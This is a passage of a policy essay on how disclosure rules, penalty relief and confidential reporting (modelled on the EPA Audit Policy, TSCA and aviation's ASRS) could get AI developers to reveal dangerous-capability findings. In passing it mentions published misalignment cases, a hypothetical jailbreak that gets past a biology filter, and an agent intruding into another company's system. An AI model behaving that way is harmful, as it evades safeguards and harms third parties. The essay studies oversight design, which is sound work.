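Nobody knows the value of p for AI developers, and it must differ between kinds of finding. It is probably close to 1 for whether a leading developer has tested a newly released model for help with biological weapons. It is lower for any particular test, or for a model that only the developer's own staff use. By this reasoning, developers probably have the most room to hide the results of particular tests and findings about unreleased models.

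### Verrecchia's model: publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, showed in 1983 that some results stay hidden even when everyone knows they exist, provided that publishing them involves some loss. Suppose a developer loses c by publishing, measured in the same units as the safety score. If developers withhold every score below a threshold T, readers assume that a silent developer has the average of those scores, T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

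Suppose a developer would gain $500 million if readers raised their estimate of its model from 0 to 1. The $50 million expected cost of publishing in the earlier example is then equivalent to 0.1 on that scale, and developers withhold every score below 0.2. A developer with a score of 0.15 would net 0.05 by publishing but gets 0.1 by staying silent. If a safe harbour cut the expected cost to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 0.04. If the cost stayed at $50 million but the move from 0 to 1 were worth only $100 million, the cost would be equivalent to 0.5, and even a developer with a perfect score would gain nothing by publishing.

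Verrecchia's model assumes that every result costs the same to publish, which Smith notes is a common criticism. Dangerous findings probably cost more to publish, because they attract more lawsuits and are more useful to attackers. Suppose the cost is 0.2 for the worst possible score and falls evenly to zero for the best, so that it still averages 0.1. The threshold then rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. A safe harbour would do more good by concentrating its protection on the worst findings than by spreading the same protection evenly.

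Smith suggests Verrecchia's explanation for settings where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's for settings where investors can't tell whether they do, as with the results of drug trials. Both situations occur in AI. OpenAI knew about the German wiki incident but outsiders did not, so they could not infer anything from its silence. A developer that announces a biology trial and then withholds the score is closer to Verrecchia's case.

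Both models assume that managers care only about the immediate reaction, but real companies publish more bad news than that assumption predicts. Smith cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found in 2020 that such models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits for releasing news too late. Similar motives could help explain why OpenAI published its own misalignment cases in September.

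### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Unravelling also depends on readers working out why a developer is silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this in a laboratory game. A sender held private information and decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The researchers also asked the players for their beliefs, to compare what senders expected receivers to do with what receivers actually did.

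Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the senders who kept quiet were mostly responding sensibly to that lack of scepticism.

A small change to the scoring example shows how much this could matter. Suppose every developer has a result, everyone knows it, and publishing is free, but half of the readers ignore silence and assume the average score of 0.5, while the other half interpret silence correctly. If a developer's gain depends on the average of its readers' beliefs, it will withhold any score below one third. Dye's model gives the same threshold when p is 0.75, but here everyone knows the results exist. If only a fifth of readers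 are naive, the threshold is one sixth.

Regulators and specialist journalists have more practice than laboratory players at noticing what a company has left out. But the condition about feedback is seldom met in AI. A receiver in a game can learn the hidden information after each round and adjust, while people who read a system card rarely find out what the developer left out, so they have few chances to learn how suspicious to be.

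### Whether a duty to disclose would reduce testing

A law requiring developers to publish every result can only force them to disclose what they know, so they can still avoid bad news by not testing.

Polinsky and Shavell analysed this problem for companies that sell possibly dangerous products. Each firm can pay to learn how risky its product is, and buyers can't see whether it has done so. Firms announce good results and withhold bad ones when disclosure is voluntary, but must reveal both when it is mandatory. Testing is worth more to a firm under the voluntary rule, so more firms test. This is partly because a firm can withhold a bad result and partly because buyers are suspicious of firms that report no results.

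In the scoring example, a developer that has to publish its result can expect a score of one half on average, which is what readers would assume about an untested model. It gains nothing by testing, so it won't pay for a test. If disclosure is voluntary and the threshold is one third, a developer that tests can expect 5/9 on average, because it can stay silent about any lower result and still get one third. A developer that doesn't test gets one third for certain, so the test is worth the difference, 2/9. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still have some reason to test under a mandatory rule, because they can adjust their prices to what they learn.

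They conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for deciding between them. Their case for voluntary disclosure is that it leads to more tests, some of which show that a product is safe, and buyers benefit from knowing so. The bad results from those extra tests remain hidden, so the case is weaker for dangerous-capability findings, where the public mostly needs the bad news.

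The case for voluntary disclosure is stronger for AI because developers can still act on what they learn from testing. Firms in the model choose how much care to take before they learn the risk, so a bad result can't make the product safer. An AI developer that finds a danger in private can still add filters or restrict access. If a disclosure duty stops it from testing, it may release the AI system without those protections.

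In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, but that buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. This favours disclosure duties for developers that sell access to their models. He also found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, so a fall in testing is not always a loss. But that finding concerns information about the value of something for sale, and it is less reassuring when the information could prevent a mass-casualty attack.

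The objection is therefore strongest when testing is optional, a bad result would hurt the developer, and the developer has little other reason to look. A thorough search for ways a model could help a novice build a biological weapon fits this description. Coding and hacking tests fit it less well, because developers need those results to improve and sell their products. So Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill would probably discourage biological testing more than coding or hacking tests.

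Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must pay for all harm regardless of how careful they were, the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome, because buyers who know they will be compensated don't need to worry about the risk. This finding doesn't carry over well to an AI catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers and the damage could exceed anything the company could pay. If firms are liable only when they are careless, the earlier results still hold.

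Mandatory disclosure can discourage testing, but a duty to test would prevent this if the government could control testing perfectly. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should then be mandatory. They also show that real testing duties are limited. American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

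In AI, a similar gap would appear in elicitation. A developer could meet a simple duty to test with a short, weak trial, and California's law lets developers choose which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. Unless a duty to test also sets a minimum level of effort, a developer can comply and still avoid learning whether its model has dangerous capabilities.

The state would also have to find out what developers know. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it sometimes can because, unlike private auditors, it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. But Dye (2013) assumes that firms with a duty to disclose still weigh the penalties and the chance of being caught before deciding whether to comply.

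### Making tests visible and reports checkable

Developers have a different reason for silence in each model, so removing one reason leaves the other. The table combines the two models, assuming a publication cost of 0.1 and a 75% chance that a developer has a result. Each figure is the score below which developers stay silent.

| | Publishing costs 0.1 | Publishing is free |
|---|---|---|
| Readers think there is a 75% chance of a result | 0.44 | 0.33 |
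| Readers know there is a result | 0.20 | 0 |

Complete immunity from every cost of publishing would lower the threshold only from 0.44 to 0.33. Telling the public that the test took place would lower it to 0.20, even without immunity. These figures depend on the assumptions, and if the cost of publishing were high enough, immunity would lower the threshold more. But immunity on its own can't produce full disclosure while developers can pass for companies that never ran the test.

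Publishing the fact that a test took place is therefore useful, even when the result has to stay confidential. The announcement should identify the model, the kind of danger, the date and the number of runs, since a company that says only that it tests its models can still choose which results to report. An outside evaluator could publish a list of the tests it has carried out, or developers could register their tests before running them, and neither step would help an attacker much.

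However, if readers know about every test and treat silence as bad news, developers will reveal most results, much as if the law required it. A developer that fears the result may then not run the test, which is the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified. Publicizing tests works best when developers must run them anyway or have strong commercial reasons to do so.

Reports also have to be checkable, because unravelling works only if a developer with a bad result can't pass it off as a good one. If developers can get a reassuring score from a weak test, readers will learn to discount all reassuring scores, including those from careful developers, who then have less reason to pay for a thorough test. Someone has to be able to confirm that the numbers are true and that the test was a serious attempt to find the danger.

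Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm could publish its results and have a reputable independent body attest to them. In AI, such a body could examine the full protocol and a version of the model without safeguards, while the public sees only the score and a description of the test that is safe to release. Confirming that the developer has left nothing out is harder, because the body would need access to records of tests the developer chose not to report.

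## Lower penalties for developers who report themselves

A lower penalty for self-reporting lets a company accept a smaller, certain loss instead of risking a larger one. This can persuade a company to reveal a danger it already knows about, but it gives a company that hasn't looked for danger much less reason to start. Most dangerous-capability findings in AI don't involve a breach of the law, so there is often no penalty to reduce.

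### When reporting costs less than silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who have done something harmful and know it. The authorities examine a fraction p of those who don't report, and anyone they catch pays a sanction s. Anyone who reports is not examined but always pays a smaller sum r. Someone who cares only about the average cost will report if r is no more than p times s.

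A company that reports also suffers losses that the regulator can't waive, such as lawsuits from victims and the departure of customers. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model has no such losses, but they are easy to add. Call them L, and let S be everything the company would lose if somebody else exposed the danger, including the full penalty. The company reports if:

r + L ≤ pS

Suppose a company that stays silent has a 0.2 chance of being exposed and would lose $500 million if it were. Staying silent then costs it $100 million on average, so it will report only if the penalty after reporting (r) and the unavoidable losses (L) total no more than $100 million. If the unavoidable losses are $50 million, the regulator can charge a penalty of up to $50 million and still get the report. If those losses are $120 million, the company will stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty.

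The chance of exposure matters as much as the discount. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.2, silence would cost only $10 million on average, and a developer facing $50 million in unavoidable losses from reporting would stay silent even if the penalty were waived. The chance is probably closer to 0.02 for an internal biology result than for an intrusion that leaves traces on another company's computers. Investigators may also miss the danger. If they did so half the time, the original limit of $100 million would fall to $50 million.

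Kaplow and Shavell show that a regulator can lower penalties for those who report themselves without encouraging violations. Someone deciding whether to break the rules already expects to pay, on average, the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the penalty for reporting equals that amount, breaking the rules is no more attractive than before. With a 20% chance of being caught, and leaving aside unavoidable losses, a regulator could cut a $500 million penalty to $100 million for companies that report and deter just as many violations. A larger cut would weaken deterrence.

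The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to examine companies that report themselves. Suppose it oversees 100 companies, 30 of them have broken a rule, and each examination costs $1 million. Examining a fifth of all the companies costs $20 million. If the 30 violators confess, examining a fifth of the remaining 70 costs $14 million. But the regulator can't stop examining companies, because then they would have no reason to confess.

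Kaplow and Shavell also consider acts of different seriousness. A company could then confess to a minor violation in the hope that the regulator will overlook a serious one. Suppose the reduced penalty is $10 million for a minor violation and $100 million for a serious one, and a company caught hiding a serious violation pays $500 million in total. A company that confesses only to the minor violation pays $10 million and risks another $490 million. To make this as costly as an honest report, the regulator must examine companies that report minor violations with a probability of 90/490, or about 18%. For companies that report nothing, the probability must be 20%.

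A company that reports a minor act should get almost no relief from scrutiny. In the model, only those who report the most serious acts avoid examination entirely. If a regulator treated every self-report as a sign of good character, companies could easily hide their worst findings by reporting only minor ones.

### Why a developer might still not test

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know what they have done, but an AI developer may have to pay for a test to find out whether its system is dangerous. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 0.1 chance of finding a danger. If the danger exists and the developer hasn't tested for it, the developer faces a 0.2 chance of losing $200 million. That loss is smaller than the $500 million it would lose for hiding a known danger, because a court or regulator is likely to be more lenient if the developer didn't know.

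A developer that doesn't test has an expected loss of:

0.1 × 0.2 × $200 million = $4 million

One that tests, and reports any danger it finds, has an expected cost of:

$2 million + 0.1(r + L)

Testing is worthwhile only if the second figure is no larger than the first:

$2 million + 0.1(r + L) ≤ $4 million

r + L ≤ $20 million

The developer would report a known danger as long as the total cost of reporting was below $100 million. But if that cost is between $20 million and $100 million, the developer won't run the test in the first place. Testing and then hiding the result isn't worthwhile either, because it would cost $12 million on average.

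The last column of the table shows the smallest loss that would make testing worthwhile for a developer that hasn't tested, assuming the same 0.2 chance of exposure.

| Cost of reporting (r + L) | Reports a danger it knows about? | Expected cost of testing and reporting | Tests when ignorance costs $4m? | Loss needed to make it test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | Yes | $4m | Yes, just | $200m |
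| $50m | Yes | $7m | No | $350m |
| $100m | Yes, just | $12m | No | $600m |

If unavoidable losses are $50 million, the developer won't test even if the regulator waives the entire penalty. Paying for the test wouldn't be enough either, because that raises the limit on unavoidable losses only from $20 million to $40 million. The regulator has to increase the untested developer's loss, here from $200 million to $350 million. A hacking test with a commercial value of $3 million to the developer would also raise the limit, to $50 million.

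Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, found a related problem that arises even without a duty to report. They assumed that a company must investigate a harm before fixing it, and that investigating makes the regulator more likely to discover the harm, for instance by creating documents and witnesses.

Suppose a harm of $100 million would cost $60 million to fix, and the regulator would discover it half the time if the company has investigated and a fifth of the time if it hasn't. A fine of $200 million gives a company that has investigated the right incentive, because leaving the harm alone costs it $100 million on average. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $40 million, less than the cost of the repair. It will therefore choose not to investigate, although fixing the harm would leave society $40 million better off, minus the cost of the investigation.

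Pfaff and Sanchirico's main solution is a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. In this example it would be $500 million, so that not investigating also costs $100 million on average. A company that investigates avoids the higher fine whether or not it fixes or discloses what it finds.

They acknowledge that regulators usually can't see how hard a company looked for violations. They propose three observable substitutes: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it. In AI, the missing information is largely how hard the developer tried to elicit dangerous capabilities. A fine based only on whether a test took place would treat a weak test like a serious one.

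### The US environmental Audit Policy

The American brewer Coors gave companies a well-known reason to fear investigating themselves. In a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, Coors found that beer spilled during manufacturing was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that the state would never have known about the violations without the review.

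The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in December 1995, after years of complaints about cases like this, and revised it in 2000. The agency divides a fine into two parts. One takes back the economic benefit of the violation, such as money the company saved by delaying spending on pollution controls. The other punishes the gravity of the violation. EPA waives all of the gravity part for a company that does the following:

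- discovers the violation through a systematic auditing programme;
- discloses it voluntarily within 21 days (the original limit was 10), before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it to;
- corrects the violation within 60 days;
- takes steps to prevent it from happening again, and cooperates with EPA throughout.

A company that discovers the violation in some other way, but meets the other conditions, gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part of the fine. On a $1 million fine made up of $400,000 for economic benefit and $600,000 for gravity, the first company would pay $400,000 and the second $550,000. EPA still collects the economic-benefit part, so a company can't save money by polluting and confessing later.

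EPA offers no relief for repeated violations or for those that caused or may cause serious harm. It will not recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the discovery and disclosure conditions and its managers did not take part in the violation, conceal it or condone it.

Industry critics considered this too little. The policy is only a guideline for EPA staff, so a company that confesses has no enforceable right to the discount. By August 2001, EPA had listed 21 states that went further by offering some form of immunity for violations that companies found themselves. Twenty of those states also kept audit documents out of court. EPA called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

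### What companies reported

EPA cited the number of reports as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But one of the agency's newsletters suggested that many of the violations were minor. Of the 600 it highlighted in March 1998, 511 came from GTE, a telephone company that had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The other 89 were missing spill-prevention plans for diesel fuel.

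Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, checked whether GTE was typical. They compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with thousands of ordinary EPA enforcement cases. Companies rarely used the policy to report actual emissions. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations they disclosed, but only 17% of those in ordinary enforcement.

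A few very large cases influence the first figure. Three cases, including GTE's, accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations, while 102 of the 137 cases had fewer than ten each. The researchers also had to sort the self-reported violations into EPA's categories themselves. Still, the difference is large, and it remained large when they assumed that every ordinary case with missing data concerned reporting.

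A paperwork violation can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know a warehouse contains a toxic chemical, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount. Those fines too indicated that the self-reported violations were less serious.

EPA's policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm, which explains part of this result. The reporting condition suggests another explanation. A company that confesses to a missing form risks few lawsuits and little bad publicity, so L is small and a modest discount is enough, while one that confesses to poisoning a river faces large losses that EPA can't waive. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributes, or how many serious violations companies found and kept quiet. Still, they show that a large number of self-reports is poor evidence that companies are revealing their most dangerous findings.

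Researchers disagree about whether enforcement encourages companies to come forward. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had been caught violating the law in the same period. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones, and companies tended to use it to disclose breaches of reporting rules rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage self-policing.

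Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached the opposite conclusion in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), finding that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. The reporting condition predicts this, because recent attention from a regulator makes exposure seem more likely. The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. All 551 companies in the control group had already attracted enforcement, so comparing them with the disclosing companies could hide the effect of enforcement on companies that regulators had left alone.

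Short and Toffel later found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, which the researchers judged to be justified. This is the best evidence that self-reporting can be more than a way to get a lower penalty. However, companies choose whether to disclose, and some may have been improving already.

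The finding is also hard to reconcile with Kaplow and Shavell's advice to keep examining companies that confess to minor violations. Reducing inspections may have done little harm when most of the companies were honest. But if AI developers learned that a few minor reports reliably brought fewer inspections, the less honest ones would have a reason to send them.

EPA did little to settle these questions. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* notes that the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had used the policy. Most had a favourable experience, but EPA did not analyse what had led them to look for violations, and a survey of users can't show why other companies did not use the policy.

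### An amnesty for overdue hazard reports

EPA had already tried penalty relief for companies that disclosed evidence of a chemical's risks, which is closer to a dangerous-capability finding. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires chemical companies to tell the agency immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Some companies had never submitted studies they had in their files. In 1991 EPA opened a Compliance Audit Program for companies willing to search their records and submit what they found.

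Participating companies paid a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other overdue study, up to $1 million per company. The law otherwise allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per day of violation, so a study withheld for a year could in theory cost a company more than $9 million. More than 120 companies joined and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

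The cap gave companies a reason to be thorough. At $6,000 each, a company reached the $1 million limit with its 167th study and could then include doubtful cases at no extra cost. Keeping back a worrying study, by contrast, might later bring the full penalty. The cap also encourages companies to send in marginal studies, and the agency has to find the important ones among them. The number of submissions therefore doesn't measure how many serious hazards EPA learned about.

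This programme is a better guide for AI than the Audit Policy because it covered findings that were not violations in themselves. A study showing that a chemical causes tumours breaks no law, just as a worrying test score for an AI model doesn't, but companies broke the law if they failed to report the study. Congress had created a duty to report hazards, so EPA could reduce the penalty for not reporting them.

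The programme dealt with studies companies already had, so it did not test whether relief leads them to run new ones. It would also be hard to repeat, because companies that expected another amnesty every few years could withhold new studies until the next one.

### What a version for AI would have to change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for leading AI developers. Its glossary describes safe harbours modelled on arrangements like the EPA's. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

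The glossary entry gives no percentages or deadlines. The paper's detailed recommendation on safe harbours covers the auditors and outside researchers who test AI systems, not developers who report themselves. Brundage and colleagues separately warn that broadly shielding developers from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse for almost everyone.

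A legislator could fill the gaps with EPA's conditions, but two of them would cause trouble. One is that EPA gives its full discount only for violations found through systematic auditing. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of an AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more extensive one $1 million or more. Neither sum would deter a large developer, but they also write that the limited audit can't detect capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation. If any audit were enough to qualify, a developer could buy the limited one and get the full discount without learning of its system's most serious dangers.

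The exclusion for violations that "may cause" serious harm is a bigger problem. EPA could exclude those cases and still receive thousands of reports about paperwork. Every dangerous-capability finding points to possible severe harm, so the same wording would exclude almost every report the rule was meant to encourage. An AI version could instead exclude cases where serious harm has already happened, or where the developer knew about a danger and released the model without dealing with it. A developer that finds the danger in time could then still qualify for lower penalties.

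Even a well-drafted rule that lowers penalties for self-reporting works only if there are penalties to lower. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulation contains few substantive safety standards and generally just requires developers to have some kind of safety policy. The violations a developer could admit to are therefore mostly failures to publish, report or follow its own plans.

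| What the developer finds | Is there a penalty to reduce? |
|---|---|
| A model scores highly on a biology test, and the developer reports it as the law requires | No |
| The developer left a similar result out of a summary that the law required | Yes, for the omission |
| Users can get past a released model's safeguards | Usually not, unless the weakness also breaches a legal duty or the developer's own published framework |
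| The developer missed the deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yes, for the delay |
| An agent got into another company's system, but the harm was below the legal threshold | Not under the state incident rules |

Most companies used the environmental Audit Policy to confess to missing paperwork, but this looks less discouraging for AI, where regulation consists largely of paperwork. A developer that admits it left an alarming test result out of its transparency report is formally confessing to a reporting violation, but the public learns about the result. Developers could also confess to trivial omissions, though, and a count of reports wouldn't distinguish these from serious ones.

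The size of the penalty also limits the effect of waiving it. If reporting costs a developer $50 million in other losses, waiving California's maximum fine reduces the total only from $51 million to $50 million. That would change the decision only for a developer whose expected cost of staying silent fell between those two figures.

Relief could matter more in Europe. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover has broken a rule and faces the maximum fine of $300 million, plus $200 million in other losses if the violation is exposed. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, silence again costs $100 million on average. Reporting costs $50 million plus whatever remains of the fine. A 75% discount leaves a fine of $75 million, so reporting would cost $125 million and the developer stays silent. It reports only if the regulator waives at least five-sixths of the fine.

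A full waiver would get the developer to make that report, but not necessarily to run the test that led to it, because the remaining $50 million is still above the $20 million limit in the testing example. The regulator would also have to penalise developers that had not seriously tried to look.

Lawmakers could create the missing penalty by making it illegal not to report, as Congress did for chemical hazards. Such laws are common in other fields. Kaplow and Shavell note that a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances in the United States can face fines or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release. Nathaniel Moran's bill would create a similar duty for AI by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities within seven days. If breaching that duty carried a substantial penalty, a regulator could offer to reduce it for a developer that missed the deadline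 and then came forward.

A permanent discount for late reports would weaken the deadline, because a developer could wait to see whether anyone noticed before reporting. The regulator could limit this by increasing the penalty with each week of delay. A one-off amnesty when the law took effect would carry less risk, if developers didn't expect another. Developers could search their old test records and submit any findings that the new law covered, much as chemical companies searched their files in 1991. Anthropic's review of its past test runs suggests that a large developer can do this.

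A duty to report can discourage testing, so it would also have to come with higher penalties for developers whose tests were too weak to find anything. To apply those penalties, the regulator would need evidence of how thoroughly each developer had tested, including the time spent, the tools supplied and whether the safeguards were off.

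## Confidential reports and limits on their use against the reporter

A regulator may ask for a developer's test records to see how hard the developer looked for danger, but a plaintiff would want the same records. Legislators can make developers more willing to share these records by restricting who sees a report and how it may be used. American aviation has had such restrictions for 50 years and now gets about 11,000 reports a month. Similar protections in cybersecurity and banking brought in millions of reports, but many were of little use.

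### Four protections and what they leave open

Suppose a developer tells a regulator in March that a jailbreak gets past the filter on its model's biological knowledge. In September a criminal uses the same jailbreak in an attack. The victims sue the developer, and the regulator considers fining it. Whether either can use the March report against the developer depends on how the law protects the report.

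Confidentiality stops officials from passing on a developer's report, but the regulator can still fine the developer for what the report describes. Victims can demand the developer's own copy in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. A freedom-of-information law, which lets anyone request government records, may also override an official's promise of confidentiality.

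California exempted developers' incident reports, and their summaries of the risks of using models internally, from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them that way. The exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer to produce a document, and on its own doesn't stop the attorney general from relying on a report in an enforcement case.

Even if a report cannot be used as evidence in court, the regulator can still use it to find other evidence. If the report mentions a series of tests in February, investigators know which logs to demand and which employees to question, and they can prove the same facts with the logs and testimony.

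A bar on using anything derived from the report also stops the regulator from using the report to find other evidence. The regulator would have to show that it learned about the jailbreak some other way, for instance from the police investigation of the September attack. American prosecutors face a similar rule when they force a witness to give self-incriminating testimony. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that they must prove their evidence against the witness came from a legitimate independent source.

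| Protection | What the regulator can still do | What a plaintiff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Use the report to investigate and punish | Demand the developer's copy in discovery; possibly request the regulator's copy |
| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | Use the report to investigate and punish | Demand the developer's copy in discovery |
| Bar on using the report as evidence | Follow its leads to other evidence | Prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses |
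| Bar on using anything derived from it | Punish on evidence from an independent source | Sue on evidence found without the report |

Even under the last of these, the victims' lawyers can ask for the February logs without relying on the March report, because the attack itself revealed the danger. A derived-use bar helps a developer much more when the report is the only way anyone would find out about the danger, as with an internal biology score. A developer that reports such a score under the bar is hardly more likely to be punished than if it had kept quiet.

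A derived-use bar can also be abused. A developer that expects an investigation could quickly report everything it has done wrong, then argue that all the evidence against it came from its own report. The regulator can guard against this by keeping a dated record of what it already knew. It can also set a short deadline for reports and exclude the worst cases, as the aviation authorities do.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

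In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, according to the system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

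FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a report travels:

1. Anyone can send NASA a form describing a safety problem, including one they caused. Most reporters are pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. Their names and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. These reports go with the names still attached.
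3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA once the names are gone, and publishes its findings.

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. It decided that people would report more freely to another agency, so NASA runs the reporting system. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and NASA has promised not to hand over anything that would identify the people involved. NASA also forbids the system's analysts and managers to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA wrote in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

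Under the federal regulation quoted in NASA (2021), the FAA will not use the reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. But if radar also shows a pilot straying into restricted airspace, the FAA can act on the radar data.

The identification strip then becomes valuable, because it proves that the pilot filed a report in time. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

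- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

In terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, the derived-use bar keeps a report from making punishment more likely, and the waiver makes punishment lighter if the FAA finds out anyway. A pilot who reports an honest mistake loses almost nothing but the time it takes to fill in the form.

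The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, or more than 130,000 a year at that rate, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). This volume shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary. A rise could mean more near-collisions or just more pilots choosing to report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a different reporting programme, warned that a fall in its own numbers that year might only reflect lower participation.

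According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the system does not verify reports. NASA also can't question the reporter further once it has returned the identification strip. A false or one-sided account can therefore stay in the database, although a hazard that 40 pilots describe independently is probably real.

Frontier AI has too few developers to protect a reporter's anonymity in the same way. If one company reports a strange result from a 16-hour virology trial, there may be no other report to compare it with, and anyone who follows the field could guess which company it came from. The waiver would also offer little protection to those who report capability results, because such results don't violate any rule.

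Using a separate recipient for reports transfers better to AI. The European AI Office both receives incident reports and punishes developers, a combination the FAA chose to avoid. The Office's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face report may convince other developers that reporting is risky. But a body modelled on NASA's system would have accepted OpenAI's inadequate report, removed the names and filed it. An AI version needs a recipient that can demand better answers but can't impose fines, and a separate regulator that never sees the reporter's file.

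### Cyber-threat sharing: strong protection and thin reports

Through the information-sharing part of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, Congress tried to get companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with the government and each other. These include the internet address an attacker is using or a method of exploiting a flaw. Congress protected companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself, exempted the information from freedom-of-information requests and limited regulators' use of it in enforcement.

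The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes cyber threat indicators between participants' computers in real time. The department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed the service every two years.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
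| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. The annual total is the sum of the collections, so it counts an indicator twice if it appears in both. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

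Most of the earlier collapse was also due to a single participant, a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators and stopped in 2022. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into the system. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

Participation fell by almost two-thirds during these years, although the law's protections did not change. Companies therefore had other reasons for leaving or staying, and better legal protection would probably not have kept those that left. The figures don't measure how many companies would have shared without any protection, so it may still have been necessary.

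In interviews for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), agencies and companies said that most indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. A hospital, for example, can do little with an internet address if it doesn't know who is using it, against whom, or whether the attack is over. The inspector general attributed the problem to the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors, and had found the same problem in its previous review. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

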